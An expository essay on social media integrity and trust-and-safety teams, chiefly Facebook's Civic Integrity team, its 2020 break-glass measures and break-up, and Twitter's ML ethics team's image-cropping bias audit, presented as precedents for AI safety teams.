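# Social media integrity and trust-and-safety teams as precedents for AI safety teams

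## Integrity teams and how platforms decide what to launch

Large social media companies employ staff to limit the harm their products do. Some remove posts that break the rules, some write the rules, and some study whether the product's design spreads harmful material. Facebook (now Meta), Twitter and other platforms expanded these staffs after 2016, and several later made deep cuts or broke up teams. This history has become a reference point in debates about artificial intelligence because AI companies now have their own safety teams.

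### Moderation, trust and safety, integrity

Content moderation means checking individual posts, comments and accounts against a platform's rules. Either a human reviewer, often a contractor, or a classifier decides whether an item stays up. A classifier is a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a given rule.

Trust and safety is the wider profession around that work. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Introduction to Trust & Safety* uses the term for all the teams that protect users from harmful and unwanted experiences, including the people who write policy and build the enforcement tools. Definitions differ, and the Atlantic Council's *Current State of Trust and Safety* (2023) lists several. In *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, Cryst, Grossman and colleagues define the field as the study of how people abuse the internet to cause human harm,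 "often using products the way they are designed to work." Their example is a threat sent through a messaging app. The app delivered the message as designed, so there is no bug to fix.

An integrity team's data scientists, engineers and product managers try to address that problem by changing the product itself, including how the feed ranks posts, which groups the platform recommends, and how many people one user may invite to a group in a day. Insiders disagree about the purpose of this work. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) quotes Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, as saying that people will exploit any optimization and that the integrity team is there to track such cases down. Massachi, who co-founded a professional body called the Integrity Institute, describes the job in *Understand Integrity Work in Social Media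 Companies to Make Them Change* as declining to optimize the growth numbers that the rest of the company pursues. Backstrom attributes harm to people misusing a sound system, while Massachi attributes it to what engineers have tuned the system to do. A team that shares Massachi's view will almost always end up asking for something that reduces growth.

Some companies keep a separate trust-and-safety team that advises product managers, and others put safety staff inside the development teams, where they look for ways someone could use a new feature for fraud or abuse. At other companies, the team grew out of the legal department and stayed close to it. Facebook's content-policy staff shared a reporting line with Public Policy, the department that deals with governments. An employee objected to this in a December 2020 internal note, *Political Influences on Content Policy*, and a colleague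 commented that Twitter kept the two apart.

### From eBay to the large platforms

Before the early 2000s, almost no technology company had a dedicated trust and safety team, according to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*. Website owners and individual administrators deleted comments and blocked spammers as they saw fit. eBay did much to establish the term "trust and safety". In 1999 it announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program" with escrow services and customer support, and in 2002 it put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a Rules, Trust and Safety team, which tried to spot fraud before the buyer's money reached the seller. Preventing fraud also helped eBay's sales, because people who expect to be cheated don't bid. On a feed funded by advertising, safety work doesn't necessarily help revenue.

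Sullivan (2023), in *Learning from the Past to Shape the Future*, names Yahoo and eBay as places where trust and safety began, and notes that the early teams had little to do with user communities or civil society. The law shaped them more. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 freed platforms from liability for what their users post and let them moderate it. The European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 also exempted hosting services, provided that they removed illegal material quickly once they knew of it. Many companies set up teams partly to comply with such rules, which is why trust and safety came to sit close to legal departments.

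Social media then multiplied trust-and-safety work. *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026) reports that by the mid-2010s the biggest companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing it. The questions they faced changed after 2016. US intelligence officials said that Russia had used Facebook to meddle in that year's presidential election, and in March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had siphoned off the personal data of tens of millions of users. Researchers at Facebook had already begun to study the company's own systems. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) describes a 2016 internal presentation in which a researcher found that 64% of people who joined extremist groups did so through Facebook's recommendation tools. Moderators could close an extremist group, but changing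 the tools that recommended it was a product decision, and Facebook's Civic Integrity team, among others, took up proposals for such changes.

Trust and safety became an organized profession at about the same time. In 2018, trust-and-safety staff began to speak publicly at conferences, and YouTube and Facebook published their first reports on how they enforced their rules. The professional association that came out of those conferences now has more than two thousand members.

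### How a proposed change becomes a launch

A product decision at a large platform usually begins with a team that wants to change something and has a theory about the effect. One Facebook team, which worked on societal violence, wanted to slow the spread of inflammatory posts in countries at risk of conflict. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, another internal Facebook note, describes three changes the team considered making to ranking, the automatic ordering of posts in a user's feed by a predicted score. The team could slow down posts that were spreading quickly from user to user, show people fewer posts that had already passed through two or more reshares, or remove a boost that the formula gave to posts likely to be shared further down the chain. None of these changes required judging what a post said, which mattered in countries where Facebook had few fact-checkers and its classifiers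 missed a lot.

The next step is an A/B test, a randomized experiment on live users. The company gives the changed product to one random group and the existing product to another, then compares the averages. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the change. The societal-violence team planned to run its test for a month in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with 3% of users spread over three test conditions and 1% as a control group. It would then compare the groups on inflammatory content, misinformation, and the core growth metrics named in the note. Those metrics were sessions and Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI), the weighted engagement score that Facebook had made the main goal of its feed.

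In a CNN report carried by KVIA, a Facebook spokeswoman described this kind of testing as standard practice before any ranking change. Krishna Gade, who managed engineering for the news feed from 2016 to 2018, told Hao that engineers discarded a new model if it reduced engagement too much, and otherwise deployed it and kept monitoring it. Models built to catch rule-breaking posts went through the same test as ranking models. Massachi explains that each team has its own measures, but every team's experiments are also judged on a few company-wide metrics, mostly for growth and engagement. A drop in misinformation therefore counts as a success for one team, but every team has to worry if sessions fall. Harm is also harder to measure than engagement. Likes and comments arrive by the million within days, but harm has to be estimated with surveys and imperfect classifiers, and the outcomes people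 fear most, such as ethnic violence, may never show up in a month-long test.

The team then takes its results to a review. Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in 2021 with a large cache of internal documents, described one such review to the congressional committee investigating the January 6 attack on the US Capitol (*Continued Interview of Frances Haugen*, 2021). The Civic Integrity Launch Review took about two hours every Thursday and also covered half-finished projects. She recalled a session about new groups, where the problem was that Facebook needed time to judge whether a group was safe, so the administrators of a banned group could reopen it under the same name with a clean record. Haugen said the participants decided that very aggressive action was not feasible because it would slightly slow the growth of groups. She was not under oath and did not know what Facebook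 did afterwards, though a reporter had told her that it did something.

Other departments, including Public Policy, also reviewed significant changes to the feed or to recommendations. The employee who wrote the December 2020 note complained that Public Policy staff "commonly veto launches which have significant negative impacts on politically sensitive actors," a line that Bloomberg News' *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* also quotes. A spokesman replied that the team behind Facebook's community standards consults many departments, including human rights, safety and engineering. His reply describes who helps write the rules and hardly addresses the complaint about vetoes over ranking.

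The largest questions went to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, briefed him on removing the boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. She told colleagues afterward that he was open to testing the idea, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Risk researchers can choose the question, propose the fix, design the test, pick the harm measures and argue their case in launch meetings, but they do not decide how much engagement the company will give up, and they cannot launch anything on their own or stop another team's launch. Most of the detail comes from Facebook, and other companies may well divide these powers differently.

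### Overrides and their possible causes

Internal risk research means the studies that a company runs on the harm its own products may cause. An override is a decision by management to reject, weaken, delay or stop what that research recommends, or to stop the research itself. A recommendation can meet with five outcomes:

- Management adopts it. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced the reshare boost for posts about civic matters and health, after early tests showed that this curbed false content.
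- Management weakens or delays it. Project Daisy, a plan to hide like counts, had positive effects on teenagers' well-being in tests and lowered engagement and revenue measures. The company dropped it on Facebook and held back the Instagram launch until May 2021, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI)*.
- Management rejects it, as Zuckerberg did when he declined to extend the reshare change to all posts.
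- Management stops or restricts the research. Hao argues that Facebook kept its Responsible AI team on the problem of biased algorithms and away from misinformation.
- Management breaks up the team, as Facebook did with Civic Integrity in December 2020.

Adopting a proposal is not an override, and breaking up a team is one only if the research stops, since staff can continue the same work under another manager. A proposal can also fall into more than one category. Facebook adopted the reshare change for some topics and rejected it for the rest, then announced in August 2021 that it was expanding tests of a similar idea for political content. This could be counted as one override, two or none.

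It is easier to establish that management overrides its researchers than why it does so. Most critics say the reason is growth, and Stepanov's memo and Haugen's account of the groups meeting both directly support that explanation. If growth is the reason, management should readily approve fixes that don't reduce engagement.

If fear of political reaction drives launch decisions, a fix will fail when it hurts a powerful politician or publisher, whatever its effect on engagement. In July 2020, Facebook staff vetoed a set of changes to group recommendations on the grounds that affected producers might accuse the company of bias during the election campaign.

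Legal exposure affects a company's research as much as its product. A written finding of harm is proof that the company knew, and Haugen attached internal documents to eight complaints to the US securities regulator. A company worried about this would restrict who may study a problem and who may read the results, even if it were willing to change the product. The same worry can also lead a company to fund safety work. Haugen told the January 6th Committee she had heard in a meeting that Civic Integrity's budget came out of the antitrust budget, though she had no document proving it.

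Then there is honest doubt about the evidence. The employee who complained about political vetoes also wrote a post against "de-amplification", a measure close to the one Stepanov had proposed. The formula that scores a post adds up two terms, the engagement expected from the user who sees it (upstream) and from the people that user passes it on to (downstream):

value = γ₁ × (upstream + γ₂ × downstream)

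An ordinary demotion of a bad post lowers γ₁, which scales the whole score, while de-amplification lowers only γ₂, the weight on the downstream term. The employee considered a team whose goal is engagement minus β times the prevalence of bad content, where β is the importance the team attaches to harm. Under that goal, a comment counts the same whoever makes it. Discounting downstream comments would therefore lose engagement that the team could have given up for harsher penalties on posts that look false or hateful, and more bad content would remain at any given level of engagement. The employee admitted to not having followed the discussion closely, but had no wish to shield management, and the objection is serious. However, doubt is also the easiest reason to profess, because an executive who dislikes what a fix would sacrifice can keep asking for better data. A good sign of whether the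 doubt is sincere is whether the decision changes when the data arrive.

In practice the motives overlap. Facebook once demoted posts from people who share hundreds of times a day, but later withdrew the measure, officially because it was "not defensible". Haugen noted that it had affected conservative sources more than liberal ones. Either political fear or a sincere objection to penalizing people for how often they share would explain the withdrawal.

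### AI safety teams and the available evidence

AI safety teams study and reduce the risks of their own company's models, which range from user harm to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. People compare them with integrity teams because both work for the firm whose product they examine, and both may recommend a delay or restriction that costs the firm money but leave the decision to somebody else. The comparison relies on the social media record because it is older and because leaks and lawsuits have made it unusually open. Cryst and colleagues observe that platforms rarely publish their own research into harm.

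The public evidence about these teams is uneven. Histories of particular teams rely on former members, and people who left angry are more willing to talk. Leaked documents show what employees wrote at the time, but one person chose them. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) published many of the more than 1,300 documents that Haugen took, in batches and with redactions. Employees often disagreed with their colleagues' notes in the comments. Court records add sworn testimony and documents that no whistleblower selected, but lawyers chose which passages to present, and allegations in a complaint are not court findings.

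Experiments can show whether a fix that researchers proposed would have worked, but they tend to be short and don't show why a manager refused it. Staffing counts are simple to compare over time, except that companies define the jobs differently and move work to contractors. Interviews can reveal motives that quantitative data miss, though the samples are small and limited to people willing to speak. Incentive models make the logic of an override explicit, but they rely on assumptions about what managers want, which is the point in dispute.

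## Facebook's Civic Integrity team and its break-up

Civic Integrity was the Facebook team responsible for elections and the platform's effects on politics. Samidh Chakrabarti led it in the years after the 2016 US election, when the company was adding staff to avoid another scandal over foreign interference. He reported to Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity. Rosen writes in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that planning for the 2020 vote began two years ahead. By the end of 2020, Civic Integrity had roughly 300 people, according to The Information. They worked on some of Facebook's most contested questions, such as what to do about posts by President Donald Trump and how the platform affected fragile countries like Myanmar.

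Members also took an informal "civic oath" to "serve the people's interest first, not Facebook's," five former employees told TIME for an October 2021 cover story, which the blog American Power (2021) reposted in part. The oath also charged the team with understanding Facebook's impact, keeping people safe and defusing angry polarization. When TIME asked whether executives held the same values, a spokesperson said that everyone at Facebook was committed to those three aims, but did not mention putting the people's interest first.

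The most detailed record of the team's work in 2020 is *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the riot. Tech Policy Press attributes it to the committee's "Purple team", which studied misinformation and violent extremism. Fresh Air (2023) noted that very little of this evidence appeared in the committee's 800-page final report. The draft contains a few obvious date errors, but it cites internal documents for most of its claims about Facebook.

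Those documents show that Facebook was better prepared for interference from Russia than from within the United States. In early 2020, staff rated the risk from domestic networks of fake accounts as "very high" because Facebook was doing nothing about them. Staff forecast that the risk would fall only to "high" even with leadership's support.

In August 2020 Rosen, Chakrabarti and Tom Alison, a vice president of engineering, received a warning about political groups on Facebook: "harmful civic groups grow faster than our integrity systems can handle." The classifiers needed two to three weeks of data to label a group properly, and a group could reach millions of views in that time. About 70 of the 100 most-viewed civic groups already failed Facebook's standards for recommending groups.

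Rosen took the warning seriously. Facebook set up a task force and a queue that sent risky groups to human reviewers, and by December this process had led it to remove 400 groups with more than a billion views in total. So the team could persuade the company to act, at least when the remedy was to enforce existing rules faster.

### The break-glass measures

Civic Integrity prepared 63 "break-glass" measures for the election. These were temporary emergency changes to ranking and features, meant to slow the spread of false claims, hate speech and calls for violence when moderators couldn't keep up. Zuckerberg was among the early skeptics, but he later supported the plan.

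One measure demoted posts in proportion to a classifier's confidence that they were hate speech. If the classifier gave a post a 10% chance of being hate speech, the ranking system lowered it by 10%. An employee called this the best tool the company had found against hate speech. Facebook used demotion because the classifier could not find much hate speech without also flagging many innocent posts. For automatic removal, Facebook required 95% precision, meaning that 95% of flagged posts had to actually break the rule. At that setting, the employee wrote, recall was about 1%, so the classifier found only about 1% of all hate speech. To reach even 10% recall, precision had to fall below 25%, meaning that more than three of every four flagged posts would be innocent.

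A company could not delete posts on those terms, but it could rank them slightly lower. The employee estimated that this demotion could reach up to 20 times as much hate speech as removal did. It would also reach many harmless posts, the drawback Facebook later cited. In April 2020, Zuckerberg had limited how strong this demotion could be out of concern for MSI, the engagement score. He eventually allowed it at full strength, but only in emergencies.

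Committee staff listed when Facebook switched several of the measures on and off:

| Measure | Switched on | Status in December 2020 | After the riot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | October 4 | Still on | Permanent |
| Stop recommending any civic groups | October 20 | Still on | Permanent |
| Slow posts with links to new or unknown websites (the "virality circuit breaker") | October 9 | Off December 10 | No restart listed |
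| Cap group invitations at 100 per user per day | Mid-October | Off December 16 | On again, later off |
| Freeze comments in groups with high rates of hate speech and incitement | Late October | Off December 1 | On again, off January 29 |
| Demote likely incitement in proportion to confidence | October 26 | Off December 3 | On again, off January 25 |
| Demote users who repeatedly post false claims | November 5 | Off December 3 | On January 14, off January 29 |
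| Demote low-quality news and boost high-quality news | November 7 | Off December 10 | On January 13, off February 16 |

The news measure started late because Zuckerberg did not want to change which outlets people saw in the last days before the vote. It relied on a score called News Ecosystem Quality, and employees nicknamed the result the "nicer news feed".

It is less clear how well the measures worked. Committee staff suggested that demoting repeat sharers may have cut views of misinformation by 42%. But the internal slide they reproduced shows that the drop came in late September, before the measure's listed start, and that misinformation's share of all views in groups stayed flat. The measures also changed the feed while outside academics were running experiments on it.

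### Why Facebook switched them off

Facebook's explanation is that the emergency had passed. Rosen writes that the company responded to signals such as spikes in reported posts, and gradually turned some measures off as those signals returned to earlier levels. The committee's evidence supports him on the signals. Facebook's metrics for violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels by the beginning of December, and the company then set December 8 as its target date for the rollback.

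Facebook also argued that the measures affected ordinary users. In *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021), an NPR story published by Michigan Public, the company calls them blunt instruments suited only to emergencies. Andy Stone, a spokesman, gave the example of slowing posts that travel through long chains of reshares. He said this reduces benign speech as much as inflammatory speech, so Facebook does it sparingly. Given the precision figures above, the company's description is fair for several measures, but less so for the virality circuit breaker, which John Hegeman, the head of News Feed, wanted to keep permanently.

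Some of the rollback had little to do with either argument. On December 8 a staff member noted that the company had turned off three measures early by mistake, including the freeze on comments in hateful groups. The company left them off because the error was "not likely to be obvious" and a fix was not "worth the risk". On December 3, company leaders had discussed a request from Senator Richard Blumenthal to keep the protections through the Georgia runoff on January 5. They held that the measures were for national events that might overwhelm the company's normal processes, and that a state election didn't qualify.

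The invitation cap is the clearest case in which growth mattered. Before the cap, one user may have been able to send as many as 2,250 invitations. Committee staff wrote that Facebook removed the cap in December because it harshly affected the growth of groups. The company restored it after the riot, and in February 2021 the Growth team "urgently" asked for an end to every break-glass measure affecting groups. An internal assessment that month found that lower limits cut confirmed invitations by 16% to 29% and the number of people joining groups by 3% to 5%. It found no significant effect on the "downstream metrics" it treated as most important. If those included measures of harm, Facebook had a reason beyond growth to doubt the cap. But Facebook also had anecdotal evidence that the cap slowed dangerous groups. On November 4 alone, it had held back 400 people in the first Stop the Steal group.

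Company representatives have overstated how many of the measures stayed in place. Media Matters quotes Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, as saying that the company kept the "vast majority" of them through the inauguration. Committee staff found that Facebook had rolled back at least 34 of the 63, so fewer than half could have run without interruption. Rosen's claim that "many" stayed in place through Inauguration Day is easier to defend. Facebook had switched off some of the measures in force on January 20 in December and restarted them after the riot. Clegg's claim may be closer to the truth if it includes those, but they were not running in the weeks before January 6. NPR reported that the invitation limits stayed on after the election, while the company records behind the committee's list show that Facebook removed them on December 16.

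### The move into Central Integrity

Rosen announced the reorganization on December 2, 2020, while the rollback was under way. Civic Integrity's staff would join Central Integrity, a larger organization under him. Its work would have three parts: long-term responses to harm, shared tools, and active monitoring. Chakrabarti was on leave, and The Information reported that he would probably look for a new role when he returned. He left the company in the fall of 2021.

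*Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* cites documents showing that managers had worked on the break-up plan for months, and that Chakrabarti himself gave feedback on proposals in the summer and fall. These documents count against the view, suggested by the timing, that the break-up was punishment for what the team was saying about the election. Friction with other teams was part of the motive. Civic Integrity clashed with Public Policy, which had final approval over its work, and other integrity teams weren't fond of it either. Rosen assured Hegeman in an email that his team's "rocky relationship" with Civic Integrity was very much on his mind as he considered new structures.

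Former employees gave a harsher account of the friction, telling the Washington Post, as quoted by Nieman Lab, that management had grown weary of the team's criticisms of the company. In a performance review, Rosen told Chakrabarti that to meet expectations he needed "zero drama" in his work with other teams. Chakrabarti took this as a veiled attempt to stop him from dissenting on critical topics. He had already used the company's message board to call for separating content policy from Public Policy, and Rosen had told him that such talk did not befit a leader.

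Several members left Facebook when Rosen announced the break-up, and others took leave or moved on, exhausted after months of election work. Haugen, who had worked on the team, stayed at the company until May 2021. She told a Senate subcommittee that the break-up had convinced her that Facebook needed outside help.

Rosen rejects the word "disband". In a statement to TIME, he said that Facebook had integrated the team into a larger one so that methods developed for elections could be used in other areas, such as health, and that the work continued. There is evidence that it did, since working groups inside the company studied harmful networks of real users in 2021 and wrote a new policy against them. But a former member told TIME that the remaining teams had "significantly less power to implement change", a complaint that Rosen's statement doesn't address.

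### "Stop the Steal" and the internal report

The first large Stop the Steal group, which spread the false claim that Democrats had stolen the election, gained about 361,000 members in the 22 hours and 23 minutes before Facebook removed it on November 5. The company had no rule against denying the election result, so it removed the group as an exception, on the grounds that it risked inciting violence. By the end of November, 321 Stop the Steal groups had appeared, and Facebook had acted against 43 of them.

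An internal task force on harmful networks studied this failure and posted its findings on the company's message board in March 2021. The next month, BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* revealed the report. BuzzFeed News published the full text after many employees lost access to it. A spokesperson said that the authors had accidentally posted it widely and then restricted access themselves. The company also said the report was the work of one team among many and "not a definitive report".

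The task force traced the growth to a small number of organizers. Of the people who joined, 67% had been invited, and 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of all invitations. In the largest group, 137 people had each invited more than 500 others, and 88 of those 137 administered other Stop the Steal groups. Nearly 43% of Stop the Steal groups had at least five items that Facebook classed as violence and incitement, compared with 0.89% of all civic groups.

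"Stop the Steal and Patriot Party", an internal Facebook report, argued that the company missed the pattern across Stop the Steal groups because it judged each group separately and acted only when that group had broken enough rules. Most posts broke none. Facebook had strong tools against fake accounts but little policy for "coordinated authentic harm", meaning harm that real people do together under their real names. The report conceded that it had been very hard at the time to distinguish an organized campaign from frightened, confused voters. It credited Facebook with containing a successor movement, the Patriot Party, sooner, partly by using break-glass measures on groups that people joined in large numbers after a ban.

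The rollback and the break-up came too late to explain the movement's original surge, although this report is often cited as proof that they let it grow. The 321 groups appeared in November, when almost all the measures in the table were running and Civic Integrity still existed. According to the report, the limits on invitations worked "only to a certain extent". Switching the measures off may have made things worse in December, and losing a dedicated team may have slowed the company's response in January.

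After the 2020 election, Chakrabarti proposed a working group to study what he called the "torrent" of posts undermining the result. By his account, Rosen refused because even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action". The refusal blocked the research itself when it could have helped most. Brian Fishman, who directed Facebook's policy on dangerous organizations, recalled no follow-up to Chakrabarti's request before January 6.

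Facebook holds that responsibility for the riot lies with the people who broke the law and those who incited them. Rosen calls it "absurd" to blame the riot on how the company handled one item on a long list. His list includes removing more than 265,000 posts that interfered with voting, pausing political ads, keeping an election operations center open past the inauguration, and banning more than 890 militarized movements. He is right about legal and moral responsibility for the attack, and right that the measures at issue were only part of the company's effort. But the task force complained more narrowly that Facebook's own systems had helped a dangerous movement to organize, and that the company had noticed too late.

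### Fewer people on elections by 2022

The next national vote, the 2022 midterms, was a test of Rosen's claim that Facebook had spread election expertise through a larger organization. The New York Times reported that June that the 2020 election team had drawn more than 300 people from across the company, and that roughly 60 people now focused primarily on elections. Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO* reproduces the opening of that story. The Times also reported that Zuckerberg met the election staff weekly in 2020, but that by 2022 they met with Clegg instead. Those passages appear in Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding*, a critical compilation by a campaign group.

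The 300 people on the election team are not necessarily the same as the 300 in Civic Integrity, since the Times counted staff from across Facebook. The Times's figures also compare a presidential election held during a pandemic with a midterm, and they omit an unknown number of people who split their time between elections and other projects. Accountable Tech describes the change as an 80% cut, which the figures don't quite support. Still, a fall of this size is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company was building on its 2020 work, especially since its top executive had turned to other things.

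In August 2022 Chakrabarti, who had left by then, observed that Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, had published midterm plans without any temporary changes to ranking. Headcounts would not show this omission, which he thought mattered much more than any single content rule. Taylor (2022) reported that Meta also cut its Responsible Innovation team that September. However, Facebook kept its bans on recommending new groups and political groups, both of which had begun as break-glass measures. The team's most lasting changes therefore reduced the company's growth somewhat, which counts against the view that growth always won.

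### Growth or political caution

Many of the people closest to these decisions thought fear of politicians mattered at least as much as growth. The best-known version of this argument is in a BuzzFeed News investigation of the policy team under Joel Kaplan, Facebook's vice president of global public policy. The investigation drew on internal documents and interviews with 14 current and former employees, according to the extract in Election Law Blog's *Deep dive from BuzzFeed*. Two former employees said Zuckerberg had softened the company's approach when it banned the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones. They thought this delayed action against militant groups such as the Oath Keepers, some of whose members later took part in the riot. A spokesman said Zuckerberg had asked for a "more nuanced" policy.

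The strongest evidence concerns exemptions from fact-checking. A publisher that collected enough strikes for false posts was supposed to lose reach. Dmitry Borodaenko, a former data scientist, told the committee about a document listing more than 30 cases in which Public Policy had removed a strike. Kaplan personally intervened for the right-wing commentator Charlie Kirk. The December 2020 Facebook note on political influence describes the US interventions as almost exclusively for conservative publishers, and quotes one request describing a partner as "extremely sensitive" and likely to complain in public about bias. Growth is a poor explanation for these cases, because one more post by Charlie Kirk would have added almost nothing to Facebook's engagement figures.

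Kaplan's own words also suggest that he was weighing political trouble rather than engagement. On November 18, 2020, executives debated whether fact-checkers could review Trump's posts once he left office. Kaplan warned against a quick public promise because, under the existing rules, Trump would almost immediately lose much of his reach while still leading his party. He added that exempting Trump would cause tremendous difficulties too.

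Tom Cunningham, a departing data scientist, wrote in December 2020 that he had seen a dozen proposals to measure the quality of news and posts "diluted or killed". Some would have affected conservative content more, and others could not be presented as what users wanted. *Joel Kaplan's Policy Team Sways Big Facebook Decisions Like Alex Jones Ban* quotes another departing researcher, who warned that integrity teams faced "increasing barriers to building safeguards".

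*Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* concludes that deference to right-leaning outlets and politicians did more than the pursuit of engagement to prevent Facebook from controlling the activity that contributed to the riot. It also blames the reporting line that content policy shared with Public Policy. A Shorenstein Center case study similarly attributes Facebook's uneven enforcement of its hate speech rules in India to trade-offs between integrity and political objectives.

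In the dispute over groups, concerns about growth and policy appear in the same email thread. When Rosen proposed slowing the growth of new political groups in 2020, he described the usual tension between growth and integrity, but added that Alison supported the slowdown. The policy side was nervous. Andy O'Connell, who ran product policy, objected that much of the content broke no written rule. He also recalled that Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, had been a "hard 'no'" on an earlier limit for 500 users who had sent 70,000 invitations to groups with false claims about vaccines, though he didn't remember why. Facebook adopted the invitation cap anyway, but later dropped it because of its effect on growth.

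No single motive explains all of these decisions. Concern for growth fits the decision on the invitation cap and Zuckerberg's early limits on demotion, while political caution fits the exemptions for publishers and the delay to the news measure. Rosen's refusal to study election denial looks more like political caution than concern for growth, because a study would not itself reduce engagement, though he may have feared that its findings would lead to changes that reduced it.

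Some employees also had sincere objections of principle. Fishman told the committee that many Stop the Steal supporters held a "genuine, misinformed view", and that banning such claims would have silenced a large part of the political right. But he had pressed the company to act more aggressively against the groups themselves. A colleague who replied to the December note wanted less intervention of every kind, complaining that Facebook was already infringing on free speech.

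### What the memos can settle

The documents are good evidence of what happened and when. Dated lists and emails show that Facebook switched measures off, that the Growth team asked it to, and that managers planned the reorganization before the election. The documents are weaker evidence of motives, partly because they come from fewer independent witnesses than it seems. The same sentence about promising safeguards that decision-makers had "prematurely stifled" appears in the BuzzFeed News story, the committee's draft and the December note, with dates of August, September and October 2020. It almost certainly comes from one memo. The December note appears under Cunningham's profile, so that note, his farewell message and his interview with the committee all come from one man.

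The evidence for Rosen's remark about "momentum" has a similar weakness, because it comes from feedback that Chakrabarti sent to human resources in January 2021, after he had lost his team. Fishman's recollection confirms that Facebook did not follow up on the request, but not why. Rosen's own account is available mostly in press statements.

Interviews also cannot show whether the riot would have been less likely if the team had survived or the measures had stayed on through January. Trump and cable television were spreading the same claims as Facebook posts, and the organizers also used other platforms. To isolate its own effect, Facebook would have needed to leave the measures on for a random group of users in December and compare them with everyone else.

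## Twitter's machine-learning ethics team

Twitter published some of its internal research, including findings that embarrassed the company, whereas the public learned about most of Facebook's through leaks. Much of the work Twitter published came from its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team. The team's initials, META, are also the name that Facebook's parent company took in October 2021.

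Accounts differ on when the team started. Gizmodo (2022) dates it to 2021, but Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) places Kyra Yee, a research engineer, on the team in September 2020. It probably began as a small research group that Twitter later expanded. Luca Belli co-founded the team and led its research, according to his Tech Policy Press contributor profile, *Luca Belli*. Rumman Chowdhury became its director in early 2021, after Twitter hired the staff of her startup, Parity AI, which helped companies audit their AI models. EMARKETER's *As ethical AI teams proliferate, will Big Tech listen?* described the team's new recruits as some of Big Tech's biggest critics. They included Kristian Lum, who had studied the use of machine learning in criminal justice. At least eight people worked on the team at some point, but Twitter doesn't seem to have published a headcount.

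In April 2021 Twitter announced that the team would lead a company-wide working group with members from research, product, and trust and safety. The group would look for unintended harms in Twitter's algorithms and help the company decide which to tackle first. Twitter also promised to share what the team learned, possibly including some of its failures.

The ethics team had an advisory role, much like that of Facebook's researchers. Chowdhury described its process in a Tech Brew interview, *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021). Engineers who ran a model answered a list of questions about it, and their answers determined whether it was rated high, medium or low risk. The ethics team and those engineers then tested the model together. Chowdhury wanted her staff to be "trusted consultants" to the product teams, and said she would be disappointed in a job that only involved publishing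 papers.

### The image-cropping audit

Twitter began cropping photos automatically in 2018, so that they took up a consistent amount of space and users could see more tweets at a glance. The software used a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first in a picture. According to *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), the model had learned from recordings of human eye movements and scored each point on a grid laid over the photo. The software then trimmed the height or width to keep the single highest-scoring point in the preview. If the left and right halves scored almost alike, it cropped to the center instead.

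In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that Twitter's image preview favored his face over a Black colleague's. Other users ran their own tests that weekend. Two weeks later, Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) said that the company had tested the model for racial and gender bias before launch and found none, but should have published the test. Twitter had put two faces side by side, recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. Two hundred trials were too few to detect a modest gap reliably, because chance alone can move the result by about 7 percentage points either way.

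Yee and colleagues ran a similar test with 10,000 random pairs per comparison, which reduced the margin of error to 1 point. They used photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that records gender and ethnic group, and compared Black women, Black men, white women and white men. A model that treated two groups alike would pick each of them half the time. The last row below comes from the paper, and the others follow from the summary in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021).

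| Comparison | Group picked more often | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

The users were right that the model had a bias, though it was smaller than many of the viral examples suggested. The racial gap depended on how the researchers ran the test. When they scored each photo separately before comparing the two, the gender gap remained, but the model now favored Black men over white men, and its preference for white women over Black women shrank. Contrast may explain the difference, because many of the photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out, and joining two photos changes what each face is contrasted with. Yee and colleagues call this explanation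 speculative.

Users had also complained that the software cropped to women's bodies. The audit found little sign of this. Out of 100 photos per gender, at most three were cropped around a point away from the head, usually something like the number on a sports jersey.

The researchers thought the software's design was part of the problem. Two faces in a group photo often have nearly equal scores, but the software uses only the highest score, so a tiny difference determines who appears in the preview. Everyone who uploads the same photo gets the same crop. The researchers named this effect "argmax bias", after the mathematical operation that picks the highest value.

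The researchers also argued that selecting white and Black faces at equal rates would not have been enough. A model that did so could still produce demeaning crops, because it doesn't account for what a picture means to the people in it. They recommended dropping saliency cropping and giving users more control over how their photos appear.

Twitter agreed that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people." In May 2021 it began showing photos of standard proportions in full on its mobile apps. Gizmodo credits the ethics team with this change, but the timing makes that less clear. Twitter had promised to rely less on automatic cropping in October 2020 and started testing full-size photos in March 2021, two months before it published the audit. The findings may have helped inside the company, but the public complaints came first. In September 2021, a spokeswoman told Tech Brew that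 removing the cropping model was still "a work in progress", with uncropped photos yet to reach the website.

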